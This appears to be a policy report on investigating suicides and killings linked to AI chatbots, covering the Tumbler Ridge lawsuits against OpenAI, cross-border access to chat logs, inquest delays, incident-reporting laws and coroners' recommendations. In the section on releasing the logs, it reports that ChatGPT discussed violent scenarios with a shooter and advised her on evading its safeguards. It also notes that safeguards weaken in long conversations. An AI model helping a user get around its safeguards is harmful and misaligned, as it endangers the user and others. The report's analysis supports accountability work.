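The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with a severe brain injury, filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI in British Columbia in March but soon withdrew it. In April their lawyers announced seven lawsuits in the federal court for northern California. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims after survivors joined the litigation around the start of September. By 19 November the total was 41, including lawsuits by the province and the local school district. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September claims, saying it had walked away from mediation.

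Money explains much of the choice of court. *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026) gives figures from John Rice, a lawyer for the families. Parents in British Columbia can recover almost nothing for the death of a child, because the law there mainly replaces lost financial support. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at roughly $475,000, even for catastrophic injuries, and have never awarded more than $1.5 million in punitive damages. California generally has no cap on pain and suffering outside medical malpractice, and punitive awards in the United States have reached billions of dollars. Sharma gave a different reason for the province's suit, which was that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the account.

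OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causation are there, "beyond a California court's subpoena power". OpenAI has also argued that the province's interest in understanding the tragedy "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies based there, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs replied in November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account had worked in California.

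The chief coroner cannot compel OpenAI because the company is in the United States, and OpenAI argues that an American court cannot compel much of the other evidence because it is in Canada. Both claims are largely right. The school, health and police records are in British Columbia, and the company's logs and reviewers are mostly in California. To decide whether a call to the police would have changed anything, an investigator would need to know what OpenAI's staff had read and what the police would have done with a warning. Police in the province could have told an investigator only what they would have done.

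OpenAI has taken the opposite position in another Canadian case, arguing that a copyright lawsuit filed by news publishers in Ontario belonged in an American court. Ontario's Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). OpenAI could sincerely hold both positions, because the copyright dispute concerns how it trained its models and the Tumbler Ridge dispute partly concerns Canadian institutions. Still, if an inquiry had to wait for such disputes to end, it might be delayed for a long time.

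OpenAI's other arguments would end the lawsuits. It contends that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. It also denies that it had any duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. A court could accept all of OpenAI's arguments without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. The families want that question answered most, and an inquest might be able to examine it.

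### The order to release the logs

Journalists published details of the conversations before any official body did. In September the American magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had discussed violent scenarios with the shooter and advised her on how to get around its safeguards. Sharma said the report shocked her, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). Three days earlier she had announced that OpenAI would not give her government the chat history. The magazine published a second report in November, but neither article named its sources, so the public could not check the quotations against the record.

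By then the logs were under seal in the California court's file, and OpenAI was asking the judge to keep them sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she held the company had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual right of access to court records. She called a blanket sealing request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published so much.

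She ordered the release for 8 December, with one main exception. Conversations about making weapons and explosives stay out of the public version for now, and the parties have 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for keeping them sealed. The plaintiffs had also asked her to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She declined, because a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

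OpenAI made three privacy arguments, and all of them failed. It pointed to the continuing police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. It referred to British Columbia's privacy law, but too vaguely, and in the month or more since the parties filed their requests, nobody from the province had claimed a privacy interest. It also relied on the Stored Communications Act, the U.S. federal law that restricts companies from disclosing users' electronic communications, but did not show that the law applies to ChatGPT.

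The order may help the inquest more than a summons would. A British Columbia coroner can admit any relevant information, even if a court would not, so the jurors could read the published logs without OpenAI's co-operation. They would still lack the sealed passages, the reviewers' notes and the managers' reasons for not calling the police, unless those also emerge in the lawsuits. This route also depends on dozens of plaintiffs and an American law firm experienced in suing technology companies. If someone died alone and the family did not sue, the inquest would have no court file to use.

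### The case for keeping conversations private

OpenAI lost its privacy argument in the Tumbler Ridge case, but a serious argument remains for protecting these conversations in general. Stanford CIS (2026), a centre at Stanford Law School that studies the internet, argues that the Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for a user's prompts and the model's responses. Corley found only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applied, so her ruling does not refute this argument, and another company could make a better case.

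People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Some who find a chatbot helpful in a crisis might stop using it if they believed officials could easily read their conversations. The logs also describe living people, such as a parent, an ex-partner or a friend with problems of their own, none of whom agreed to be discussed at an inquest. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, whose work the Stanford centre discusses, also expects police to begin searching chatbot logs for everyone who typed certain words, as they already do with search engines.

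A coroner's notice also has fewer checks than a warrant. In England the coroner issues it without another judge's approval and then decides any objection to it. If American companies had to obey such notices from abroad, they would have to explain why they obeyed an English coroner but refused an official in a country that persecutes its critics. The rule that foreign officials need an American judge's approval is crude, and it left Leo Barber's coroner without evidence, but it also protects many people whom nobody is investigating.

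The argument is weaker for an inquest than for a police search because the user is dead, the inquiry concerns one account, and its purpose is to establish how that person died. Courts have also found ways to limit the intrusion when they order disclosure. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs for a copyright case (Law360, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders*, 2025). According to National Law Review, Sidney Stein, the judge who reviewed the dispute, thought it important that users had submitted their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, and courts are likely to rely on removing names and restricting who may see the data.

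In an inquest, the restrictions would have to apply to who reads the conversation and how much becomes public, because removing names would not help when everyone knows whose conversation it is. Under British Columbia's Act, the coroner can already make participants sign a promise of confidentiality before giving them records, and can close part of the hearing or ban publication to protect someone's privacy or a child's well-being. Before publishing a report, the chief coroner must weigh the public interest against the privacy of the people it identifies. In England, Durran advises coroners to ask only for records from a relevant period and to redact what they receive before sharing it with interested persons.

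### What an AI inquiry body would need

English law treats whether a company must keep data separately from whether anyone may read them. An AI inquiry body should do the same, for people of any age and for every kind of chatbot. Keeping one dead user's account intrudes on few people. In the copyright case, by contrast, Stein made OpenAI continue preserving its logs in bulk. They eventually numbered tens of billions, almost all from people with no connection to the dispute.

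The preservation order would have to go out as soon as a coroner learned of a possible suicide, without waiting for someone to mention a chatbot. One young woman's parents found her ChatGPT conversations five months after she died. If a provider deleted logs after 30 days, a notice sent then would be four months too late. The inquiry body could send the largest providers the person's name, email address and phone number, and a provider that found no account would confirm that it had none, as online services already do in England.

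Many of these notices would concern people who had never used the service. Several companies would learn from each notice that a named person had died, so the body would need a rule forbidding them to use the information for anything else. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because nobody can recover a deleted log.

The order should also cover more than the user's own data. An English preservation notice applies to information relating to the child, which would include the child's conversations and probably the safety flags on the account, but might not include the model version or the standing instructions in use that night. The order should last until the inquiry closes, so that nobody loses evidence by missing a renewal date.

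Getting access is harder. A country could require any company that offers a chatbot to its residents to appoint a local representative who could accept notices and produce records, and could enforce this with fines on Ofcom's scale. That would give Baidwan's court somebody to order, but it would not solve Gritt's problem, because Google has a large British business and still told him that American law forbade it to comply. If Google was right, a bigger fine would only have forced it to choose which country's law to break.

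Governments could remove that conflict by treaty. Since 2022 an agreement between the UK and the United States has let British authorities demand data directly from American companies, but only to deal with serious crime. An inquest into a suicide is not a criminal investigation, so coroners cannot use the agreement. The two governments could extend it to official investigations of deaths, perhaps with a judge approving each request. That would take years, and every other country would need its own agreement.

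Two American rules might help sooner. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code allows a federal district court to order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for a proceeding before a foreign tribunal, and an inquest may well qualify. If other judges share Corley's doubt that the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, a coroner could ask the federal court in San Francisco for one user's logs. The judge would have discretion to refuse, and the company could appeal, but an American judge's approval should answer much of the privacy objection.

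The other rule is that the Stored Communications Act lets a company disclose messages if the user consents. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts held, in a case about a dead man's Yahoo account, that his personal representatives could consent on his behalf. The Act does not require a company to disclose messages even with consent, but a country could require it through its own law. A company that had the family's written consent could not then cite the American prohibition as a reason to refuse. Companies could also ask users in advance whether an official investigating their death may read their conversations.

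Most families would probably want answers, as Leo Barber's parents did when they gave the police his passwords. But some of the most important conversations will be about the family, and the relative whose consent the law requires may be the person the logs describe. An inquiry body should therefore hear relatives' objections and let a judge overrule them.

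## How long do inquests take, and is that too slow for AI?

The average inquest in England and Wales takes about seven months, and some take more than five years. ChatGPT's main model can change several times in that period, so a coroner may make findings about a product that is no longer available.

### From the report of a death to a conclusion

A coroner who decides that a death needs an inquest must open one as soon as reasonably practicable. The opening usually lasts a few minutes. The coroner records who died, sets dates for later hearings if possible, and adjourns. The family can then get an interim death certificate and begin to deal with the estate. Over the following months the coroner's officers collect statements, post-mortem results and reports from bodies such as hospitals. Before the final hearing in a complicated case, the coroner also holds a pre-inquest review, where the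 interested persons argue about scope, witnesses and disclosure.

*The Coroners (Inquests) Rules 2013* require the coroner to finish within six months of learning of the death, or as soon as reasonably practicable after that, so a coroner who takes three years has not necessarily broken the rule. The coroner must report any case still open after 12 months to the Chief Coroner and give reasons, according to the official guide for bereaved people. A man who had waited two years for his partner's inquest quoted that guide in Hello Rayo's *Isle of Wight man waiting 2 years for Inquest into partner's death*.

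Criminal cases cause some of the longest interruptions. Under the Coroners and Justice Act, a coroner must normally suspend an investigation if prosecutors have charged someone with a homicide offence over the death, or if a prosecutor requests a suspension because someone may be charged. The Act counts encouraging or assisting suicide as a homicide offence for this purpose, so an inquest could stop while police investigated someone at a chatbot company for that crime. The coroner resumes afterwards only if there is sufficient reason. In 2025 coroners decided not to resume 793 suspended investigations because criminal proceedings had answered the statutory questions well enough, according to *Coroners statistics 2025*.

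Coroners also wait for other investigators. In *Report of the Chief Coroner to the Lord Chancellor*, Durran (2025) names the workplace safety regulator, the prisons ombudsman, the police complaints body and the specialist accident investigators, and thinks coroners increasingly depend on how fast these agencies finish their work. OnTheWight reports that on the Isle of Wight, a forensic report on a fatal road collision takes about 18 months on average, and a marine accident investigation can take more than two and a half years.

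No such agency exists for chatbots, so a coroner investigating an AI-linked suicide has no specialist report to wait for or rely on. If a government created an AI inquiry body and left inquests as they are, coroners would probably wait for its reports too.

### What the official figures count

The Ministry of Justice estimates that inquests completed in 2025 took an average of 31.3 weeks from the report of the death, almost the same as in 2024. Coroners finished 29 per cent within three months and 56 per cent within six. About 7,400 inquests, or 19 per cent, took more than a year. The average varied from 11.2 weeks in the fastest coroner area to 77.4 in the slowest. The Ministry advises against comparing areas directly, because some have more staff than others and some contain large hospitals or prisons.

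Cases that have lasted more than a year are also unevenly spread. Durran's list for the end of 2024 shows 5,836 of them, with 555 in Devon, Plymouth and Torbay, 422 in the Isle of Wight and 9 in Coventry. Seven of the 76 areas listed had two-fifths of the total. The national figure was 1,467 in 2014–15, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Chief Coroner reports dramatic reduction in delays in coroner cases*, and 4,812 in 2022 and 6,149 in 2023, according to the Law Gazette. In her report for 2025, the Chief Coroner (2026) made consistency across England and Wales one of her two areas of focus.

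The average duration counts only finished inquests. At the end of 2023 the average coroner area had 242 unfinished ones, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Coroners* (2025). That figure implies roughly 19,000 nationally. When an MP asked how many inquests were in progress in England in March 2026, the minister replied that the government does not collect real-time data centrally (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

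Average inquest times can mislead because they count only concluded cases. The Isle of Wight's coroner concluded 38 inquests in 2024, with an average wait of 76 weeks (OnTheWight, 2025), but that average leaves out the families still waiting at the end of the year. A coroner who finishes new cases and neglects old ones will therefore look faster than one who clears the old cases.

The average also combines very different proceedings. Nearly two-thirds of the inquests that ended in 2025 took place entirely on paper or used written evidence instead of live testimony. These are probably much quicker than a hearing where a company's lawyers question witnesses, so a family facing an AI company at an inquest will probably wait longer than 31 weeks.

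### How much of the delay is avoidable

Some of the delay comes from a shortage of staff and courtrooms. Local councils pay for coroners, and Isle of Wight Council blamed its backlog on difficulty recruiting staff and a lack of suitable court space, according to the BBC's *Coroner delays leave families feeling 'forgotten'*. The island's coroner received a formal warning over one four-year delay, according to the BBC's *Coroner given warning over four-year inquest delay*. The Judicial Conduct Investigations Office said the two officials who issued the warning had taken into account the pressure on coroners since the pandemic.

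Money and attention helped reduce the backlog. By December 2025 the island had cut its cases over a year old from 422 to 197, and its coroner had concluded 236 inquests that year. In Staffordshire, cases over a year old fell from 136 to 99 after the service recruited one temporary coroner (Corrigan 2025, *Fall in Staffordshire's inquest backlog*).

An inquest into a chatbot company's conduct might need several expert witnesses and weeks of court time, which could easily overload a small council. Durran describes this problem in inquests led by a senior judge, which often take years. The government has no formal policy of funding these inquests centrally, so the local council pays and may have less to spend on routine cases.

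Faster inquests are not always better. Many of the Isle of Wight's 236 inquests relied on documents alone, and IW Observer's *Welcome new promise of transparency from coroner* (2025) reports that some families objected to losing the chance to give evidence in public. The High Court quashed Julian Sweeney's brief inquest, so four years after his death his family is still waiting for the matter to be settled.

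### Five inquests from death to hearing

The table gives the time from death to the inquest in three cases from British Columbia and two from England that involved online evidence.

| Death | Date of death | Inquest | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon shootings, British Columbia | 5 April 1996 | September 1996 | Just over 5 months |
| Luca Cella Walker, Hampshire | 4 May 2025 | 31 March 2026 | Nearly 11 months |
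| Chase de Balinhard, British Columbia | 9 February 2025 | 9–20 November 2026 | 21 months |
| Molly Russell, London | November 2017 | 20–30 September 2022 | 58 months |
| Jared Lowndes, British Columbia | July 2021 | Due to start 7 December 2026 | 65 months |

Isle of Wight Council's *Inquest dates* listed an even longer wait, with a hearing in February 2026 into a death in May 2020, 69 months earlier.

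In Vernon, a gunman killed nine members of two families and then himself, so he could not be prosecuted. Mackin (2026), in *Coroner's Inquest Ordered Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting*, recalls that the province's attorney general announced an expedited inquest. The Tumbler Ridge killer is also dead, and the chief coroner has promised that the inquest won't wait in the ordinary queue, but its timing still depends on the police investigation.

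The other two British Columbia deaths were police shootings, which the Independent Investigations Office, a separate agency, examines before any inquest. The BC Coroners Service verdict on Chase's death includes a recommendation that this office consider telling families more clearly what it can share, what it cannot yet share, and why. Lowndes's family has waited more than three times as long for a hearing. BC Gov News' *Coroner's inquest scheduled into death of Jared Lowndes* (2026) announced the hearing less than three weeks before it was due to begin.

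The two English cases suggest that how long an inquest takes depends partly on how much the coroner tries to find out about the company. Press accounts of Luca's inquest mention no internal records from OpenAI, whereas the coroner in Molly's heard from executives of two companies. Molly's inquest took five times as long and produced a reasoned finding on how the platforms had contributed to her death.

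### How long a model stays in service

When Luca died, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had added to the app in May 2024. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on 7 August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts on 13 February 2026, six and a half weeks before Luca's inquest.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 21 months, unusually long for a recent model. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 on the same day, nine months after adding it in May 2025. It also removed GPT-5 that day, after 27 weeks, four weeks less than the average English inquest takes. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and retired it almost exactly a year later.

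These figures overstate the time available to a coroner, because a death can happen at any point while a model is in service. If a model is in service for nine months and a death is equally likely at any time, an average of four and a half months remain after the death. Only an inquest that finished unusually quickly could lead to a change in that model while people were still using it.

Retiring a model does not destroy it. OpenAI left GPT-4o available to outside developers when it removed it from ChatGPT, and Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. An inquiry could therefore still test an old version if the company co-operated, so losing the conversation logs is a more serious problem.

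### When a late finding still helps

A late finding does little for safety if the fault existed only in a version that has since been withdrawn. OpenAI, for example, soon withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. If a coroner found a year later that the update had contributed to a death, the finding would matter to the family and perhaps to a court, but it would not protect anyone from the update, because nobody could still use it.

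Other faults come from decisions that companies can carry from one model to the next without reconsidering them. Companies decide whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, whether an exchange can continue after repeated warnings, and whether a person reviews the accounts that software flags. They also set the threshold for telling parents or the police, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shootings.

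In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It said a model might correctly suggest a helpline at first and then, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards. This weakness could affect any model that handles long exchanges, and a new version might reduce it without removing it. Testers could therefore use a 2026 finding about a 2025 conversation to check the current product for the same weakness.

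Molly Russell's inquest shows that a late finding can still be useful. When it ended, social media companies were still using algorithms to recommend posts to children, so the coroner's concerns applied to services still in use.

A finding stays useful after a model is retired only if it describes the fault in terms that apply to later models. If the finding is that GPT-4o gave a dangerous answer on a particular night, the company can reply that it has retired GPT-4o. But if the finding is that the chatbot kept answering after it had recognised a suicide risk, investigators could test the current model for the same fault in an afternoon. The test would show whether others face the same danger, though not what happened to the person who died.

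### Warnings before the inquest ends

An English coroner can sometimes send a PFD report before finishing an inquest because, as Durran explains, the duty can arise from evidence in "an investigation or inquest". Fiona Wilcox, the coroner responsible for investigating the deaths in the Grenfell Tower fire of June 2017, did this in September 2018. She wrote to NHS England about health screening for people exposed to the smoke, years before any inquest could have ended.

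The regulations allow a coroner to send a report only after considering all the evidence they think relevant to the investigation. A coroner who is still waiting for a company's records may feel unable to send one, even if the conversation on the dead person's phone is alarming enough to justify one by itself.

Without that condition, a coroner in Luca's position could have acted much sooner. Police had the phone, so a warning could in principle have reached OpenAI in the summer of 2025, while GPT-4o was still the default. An AI inquiry body should have the power to warn early on incomplete evidence, provided it says plainly what it does not yet know and corrects the warning if later evidence contradicts it.

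Accident investigators already publish in stages. International aviation rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days of a serious accident and a final one within a year if possible. The preliminary report gives confirmed facts, such as the flight path or the condition of the wreckage, and usually leaves the cause open. After a death involving a chatbot, investigators might first publish the model version, the times of the messages and any safety alerts, without judging whether the replies contributed.

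### Legal deadlines for AI incident reports

Governments have begun to require companies to report some AI incidents within days. The main laws differ in which incidents they cover and when they apply.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally intensive models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
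| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or policing | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harms | August 2026 on paper; December 2027 or later in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 10 days for a death under a voluntary code | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |

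The third row has two dates because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. Article 73 covers little until those rules take effect.

Neither American law is likely to cover a suicide that follows months of conversation. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which include injuries or deaths caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's legislators modelled the final version of their law on California's, so it probably has the same gap. From July 2027, a separate Californian law on companion chatbots will require annual reports that include how often operators referred users to crisis services, but these reports are not investigations of individual deaths.

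The EU's definition is much broader. A "serious incident" includes any in which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to a single death, and Article 55 covers the models behind the largest chatbots. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have agreed to update their reports at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

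### What a company can establish within days

Within ten days of learning of a death, a company could identify the account, preserve the logs, record the model version and its standing instructions, and list any safety alerts and what staff did about them. Coroners have great trouble getting this information later. If several reports in one month involved the same model version, a regulator might also notice a pattern that separate coroners would miss.

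The company could not establish the cause of death. It would not have the post-mortem results, the person's medical notes, the messages they sent to friends or their family's account of the preceding weeks. It would probably not know whether the person meant to die. It would also be describing its own conduct, and could choose which parts of a long conversation to mention.

Reporting can also be slower than it seems, because the deadline runs from the day the company finds out. If the parents who found their daughter's ChatGPT conversations five months after her death had told OpenAI that day, a report filed within ten days would still have been too late to save the logs under a 30-day deletion policy.

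Deciding which deaths to report is harder still. If companies had to report every user who died by suicide, regulators would receive hundreds of reports a week from the United States alone. The EU's rules avoid this by requiring a report only when there is a link between the system and the death. But the company has to decide whether there is a link within days and with little of the evidence, while a coroner can take months to answer the same question. A company that fears a lawsuit also has an incentive to decide that there was no link.

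A more factual trigger would work better. A company could be required to report a user's suicide if it finds that the user had discussed suicide with the chatbot in, say, the previous 30 days. Some reports would still cover deaths to which the chatbot contributed nothing, but staff could apply the rule without deciding what caused the death.

Wei and Heim point out that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because people report less openly when they expect a fine. They suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems. Companies can be fined for breaking the American and EU laws, so they are likely to have lawyers write the reports and to include little more than the law requires.

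The incident reports may also never reach a coroner. California exempts them from its public records law, and in the EU they go to regulators. Unless officials pass them on, a coroner could spend months trying to obtain facts that the company had already reported.

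## How often are coroners' recommendations acted on?

Coroners can recommend ways to prevent further deaths, but they depend on others to carry them out. In Victoria, organisations told researchers that they had carried out about a third of coroners' recommendations because a coroner had made them, and had already carried out another third beforehand. Nobody has comparable figures for England and Wales. The percentages in press reports there usually show how many organisations replied to a coroner, or how many replies were published online.

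Several measures are easy to confuse. The response rate is the share of reports or recommendations that receive a reply, whatever the reply says. A stricter version counts only replies that arrive by the legal deadline. The implementation rate is the share of recommendations that the recipient carries out. The most important measure is how many deaths the changes prevent. The response rate can mislead because a prompt refusal raises it, while an organisation that fixes the fault without replying lowers it, even though the fix may save lives.

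### What an English coroner can ask for

PFD reports are secondary to the inquest, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), a chapter of the Chief Coroner's guidance. Coroners should not prolong an inquest to gather evidence for one. Since 2013, they have had to write a report if the investigation raises a concern that circumstances creating a risk of other deaths will occur or continue, and they think somebody should act to reduce that risk. The bar for a concern is fairly low. Whether anybody should act is more a matter of opinion, and the High Court has held that two coroners could reasonably disagree about it on the same facts. A coroner may also consider whether the recipient has any realistic prospect of acting, since it may, for example, lack the money.

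The report describes a problem but must not prescribe the solution. For example, a coroner may propose that an organisation review its training, but may not suggest what the review should conclude. Durran complains that the press regularly calls the contents "recommendations", which gives the public unrealistic expectations. The rule also makes implementation hard to measure, because there is no specific instruction to compare with what the recipient did. An English coroner could warn a chatbot company that its safeguards seemed to weaken in long conversations, but could not advise it, as a jury in British Columbia could, to end a conversation after a certain number of warnings.

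The recipient has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner allows more time. It must describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing, so a reasoned refusal is lawful. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs* (2026) confirms that coroners do not assess replies, cannot enforce action and cannot punish a recipient who does not reply. Coroners can, however, fine an organisation for withholding evidence about a death.

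Under the Chief Coroner's guidance, coroners would exceed their powers if they chased a missing reply or asked for more detail when a reply was vague. If no reply comes, they can write to the bereaved family to explain, in neutral terms, that the recipient of the recommendations has broken the law, and copy the letter to that recipient in the hope of prompting an answer. They can also pass an inadequate reply to someone who may find it useful, such as a national regulator.

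If an organisation has already dealt with the risk, the coroner has no reason to write a report, so the figures miss some successful inquests. The guidance suggests that coroners may want to let likely recipients show what they have changed, and organisations therefore have a good reason to fix faults before the hearing. An AI company might avoid a report by telling the coroner that it had retired the model in question. A coroner who suspected that other chatbots had the same weakness could still write to a national body, as the guidance advises when a local fix leaves a wider problem.

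### How many reports get a reply

The newest overall figures come from Georgia Richards's Preventable Deaths Tracker. The Times used them in a January 2025 article, which Patient Safety Learning (2025), a British charity, summarises. Of all the reports since 2013, 1,495 (28 per cent) had no reply, 741 (14 per cent) had replies from only some of the recipients, and the remaining 58 per cent had replies from all of them.

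The article also claimed that acting on coroners' concerns could prevent thousands of deaths every year, and cited almost 82,000 "preventable" deaths in 2022. That figure, from the Office for National Statistics, covers deaths that public health measures and early prevention could in principle have avoided, whether or not a coroner investigated them. Neither it nor the response rate shows how many deaths would have been prevented if more organisations had replied.

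The Tracker collects its data from the judiciary's website, so "no reply" means only that none appeared there. Richards (2024) compared ambulance services in *Deaths in the NHS* and found that the site held replies to 67 per cent of the reports sent to the best two services and 35 per cent of those sent to London's. London's service may have replied less often, but its replies may also have been less likely to reach the website.

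*Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* (Anis, Heneghan and colleagues, 2021) has the same limitation but gives more detail. Two people independently screened each of the 3,037 PFD reports on the website from July 2013 to December 2019. They found 113 in which an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots), or the lack of one, had played a part. Coroners had sent these to 181 recipients, counting an organisation each time it received one. The site held replies from 72 of them, or 40 per cent. It held on-time replies from 29 per cent of recipients and late replies from 11 per cent.

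NHS bodies had answered 60 of the 118 reports they received, government bodies 5 of 17 and care homes 1 of 9. Private companies had answered 1 of 4, too few to draw conclusions about companies in general, let alone a large AI developer with its own legal department.

*The limits of PFD Reports* (2026), by the law firm Hill Dickinson, states that 62 per cent of PFD reports on maternal deaths received no response. The article does not name the study behind this figure, give the number of reports or explain whether the researchers could have missed unpublished replies. It also presents the figure as proof that organisations routinely failed to act on the reports, but a missing reply does not show that an organisation failed to act.

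The Chief Coroner's own lists suggest that missing replies are much rarer. Since December 2024 her office has published a list every six months of reports that still lack a reply, after checking with coroners' offices. The newest list, dated 30 June 2026, has three reports, whose recipients included Cornwall Council, NHS England and an NHS trust in Greater Manchester (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports*, 2026). The two lists for 2025 cover replies due over a full year and contain 21 reports in total, about 3 per cent of the roughly 650 to 700 that coroners issue annually.

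| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable Deaths Tracker, via Patient Safety Learning | Reports with replies on the website, 2013 to January 2025 | 58% complete, 14% partial, 28% none |
| Anis and colleagues | Recipients with replies on the website, anticoagulant deaths, 2013–2019 | 40% replied, 29% on time |
| Chief Coroner's lists | Reports that coroners' offices confirm lack a reply, due December 2024 to December 2025 | About 3% with a reply missing |

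The gap between 28 per cent and 3 per cent has several likely causes. The Tracker's total includes many older reports, from years when nobody published a list of the recipients who had not answered. The lists leave out recipients who were given more time to reply, and the office removes names once a late reply arrives, so the lists do not show how many organisations met the deadline. Some replies also never appear online. If organisations answered 90 of 100 reports but 20 of those replies were not published, the website would show 30 reports without a reply, when only 10 had gone unanswered.

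Under the publication policy that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary adopted in 2026, the Chief Coroner may withhold a reply that would make no sense after redaction or that tries to challenge a coroner's decision. An AI company that disputed a finding about its chatbot in its reply might therefore look, on the website, as if it had never answered. Google's reply about Leo Barber is not on the website, and Google is not on the list for that period either.

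The lists also show some answered reports as unanswered. Ministers told Parliament in March 2026 that the prison service had already answered three reports on the first list. According to Parallel Parliament's *Christopher MacGillivray* (2026), it replied to one in August 2024, the month after the deadline. Parallel Parliament's *Daniel Beckford* (2026) records that it answered another in January 2025. The minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Yuri Hatton* (2026) that the third report, dated June 2024, had not reached the prison service until November, for reasons nobody could explain.

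All three were still on the judiciary's page when it added the June 2026 list. The page showed 29 reports issued in 2024, although Durran had counted only 16 with a reply outstanding the year before. So the share of recent reports that nobody answers is probably a few per cent. The share answered on time is unknown.

### What happened to 164 recommendations in Victoria

The best evidence on whether organisations act on coroners' recommendations comes from Victoria, where coroners can recommend specific changes. Since November 2009, public bodies there have had to answer each recommendation in writing within three months, though they may reject it, and the court publishes the answers. Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, thought these answers too vague to show what organisations had done, so they ran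 a survey. On average 13 months after a recommendation arrived, they sought out the most senior person in the organisation who knew how it had been handled.

The researchers sent out 153 surveys, some to the same organisation about different cases, and got 90 back (59 per cent). The returned surveys covered 164 recommendations arising from 86 deaths, most often in transport, health care or drowning accidents.

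| What the organisation reported | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It acted on the recommendation | 60 | 37% |
| It had taken the same action for another reason | 59 | 36% |
| It did not take the action | 45 | 27% |

If the middle row counts as a success, organisations ended up doing what the coroner wanted 73 per cent of the time. If those recommendations are left out as redundant, organisations accepted 60 of the remaining 105, or 57 per cent. The 60 accepted recommendations include nine that organisations had resolved to act on without yet deciding how.

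The middle row may also understate the inquest's influence. The organisation's own investigation had prompted the change in 28 of the 59 cases, but in 12 the coroner's investigation had prompted it before any recommendation arrived. The recommendations appeared almost three years after the death on average, long enough for many to be out of date, although those that organisations accepted or rejected had taken just as long.

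When organisations refused, they most often said that the change was not logistically viable (18 of 45 recommendations), irrelevant to their work (16) or too expensive (11). Only three refusals cited unclear wording. The researchers did not check these explanations, and some may have been excuses for rejecting sound advice. Organisations that accepted a recommendation nearly always said they wanted to prevent deaths. However, 37 of 60 also mentioned their reputation, and 31 mentioned that they had to reply and that the court would publish the reply.

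The study probably overstates how often organisations act on recommendations. It relied on their accounts of their own conduct and was open only to those that had already replied to the coroner. Organisations that ignored the survey may have done less. Another three, which had received recommendations in 34 cases, declined in advance to take part. Sutherland and colleagues describe the uptake as a kind of best case. Only five of the 90 responses came from private companies, so the study cannot be used to predict what an AI company would do.

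Earlier Australian studies, which Sutherland and colleagues review, produced figures from 39 to 68 per cent. The 39 per cent, also for Victoria, came from researchers who could not tell what had happened to a third of the recommendations. The 68 per cent came from a review of government agencies in Queensland, which did not separate changes made before the recommendation from those made after it. Combining those two groups in Sutherland and colleagues' data gives the 73 per cent above. Whether coroners appear to be ignored or heeded could therefore depend largely on how responses are counted.

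New Zealand publishes coroners' warnings but apparently no figures on how often they are acted on. *57 Deaths, One Warning* (Tukaki, 2026) describes a digest of 57 findings from the first three months of 2026, which the Chief Coroner's office compiled to show which dangers recur. Tukaki gives no figure for how many earlier recommendations were carried out.

### Whether the warnings save lives

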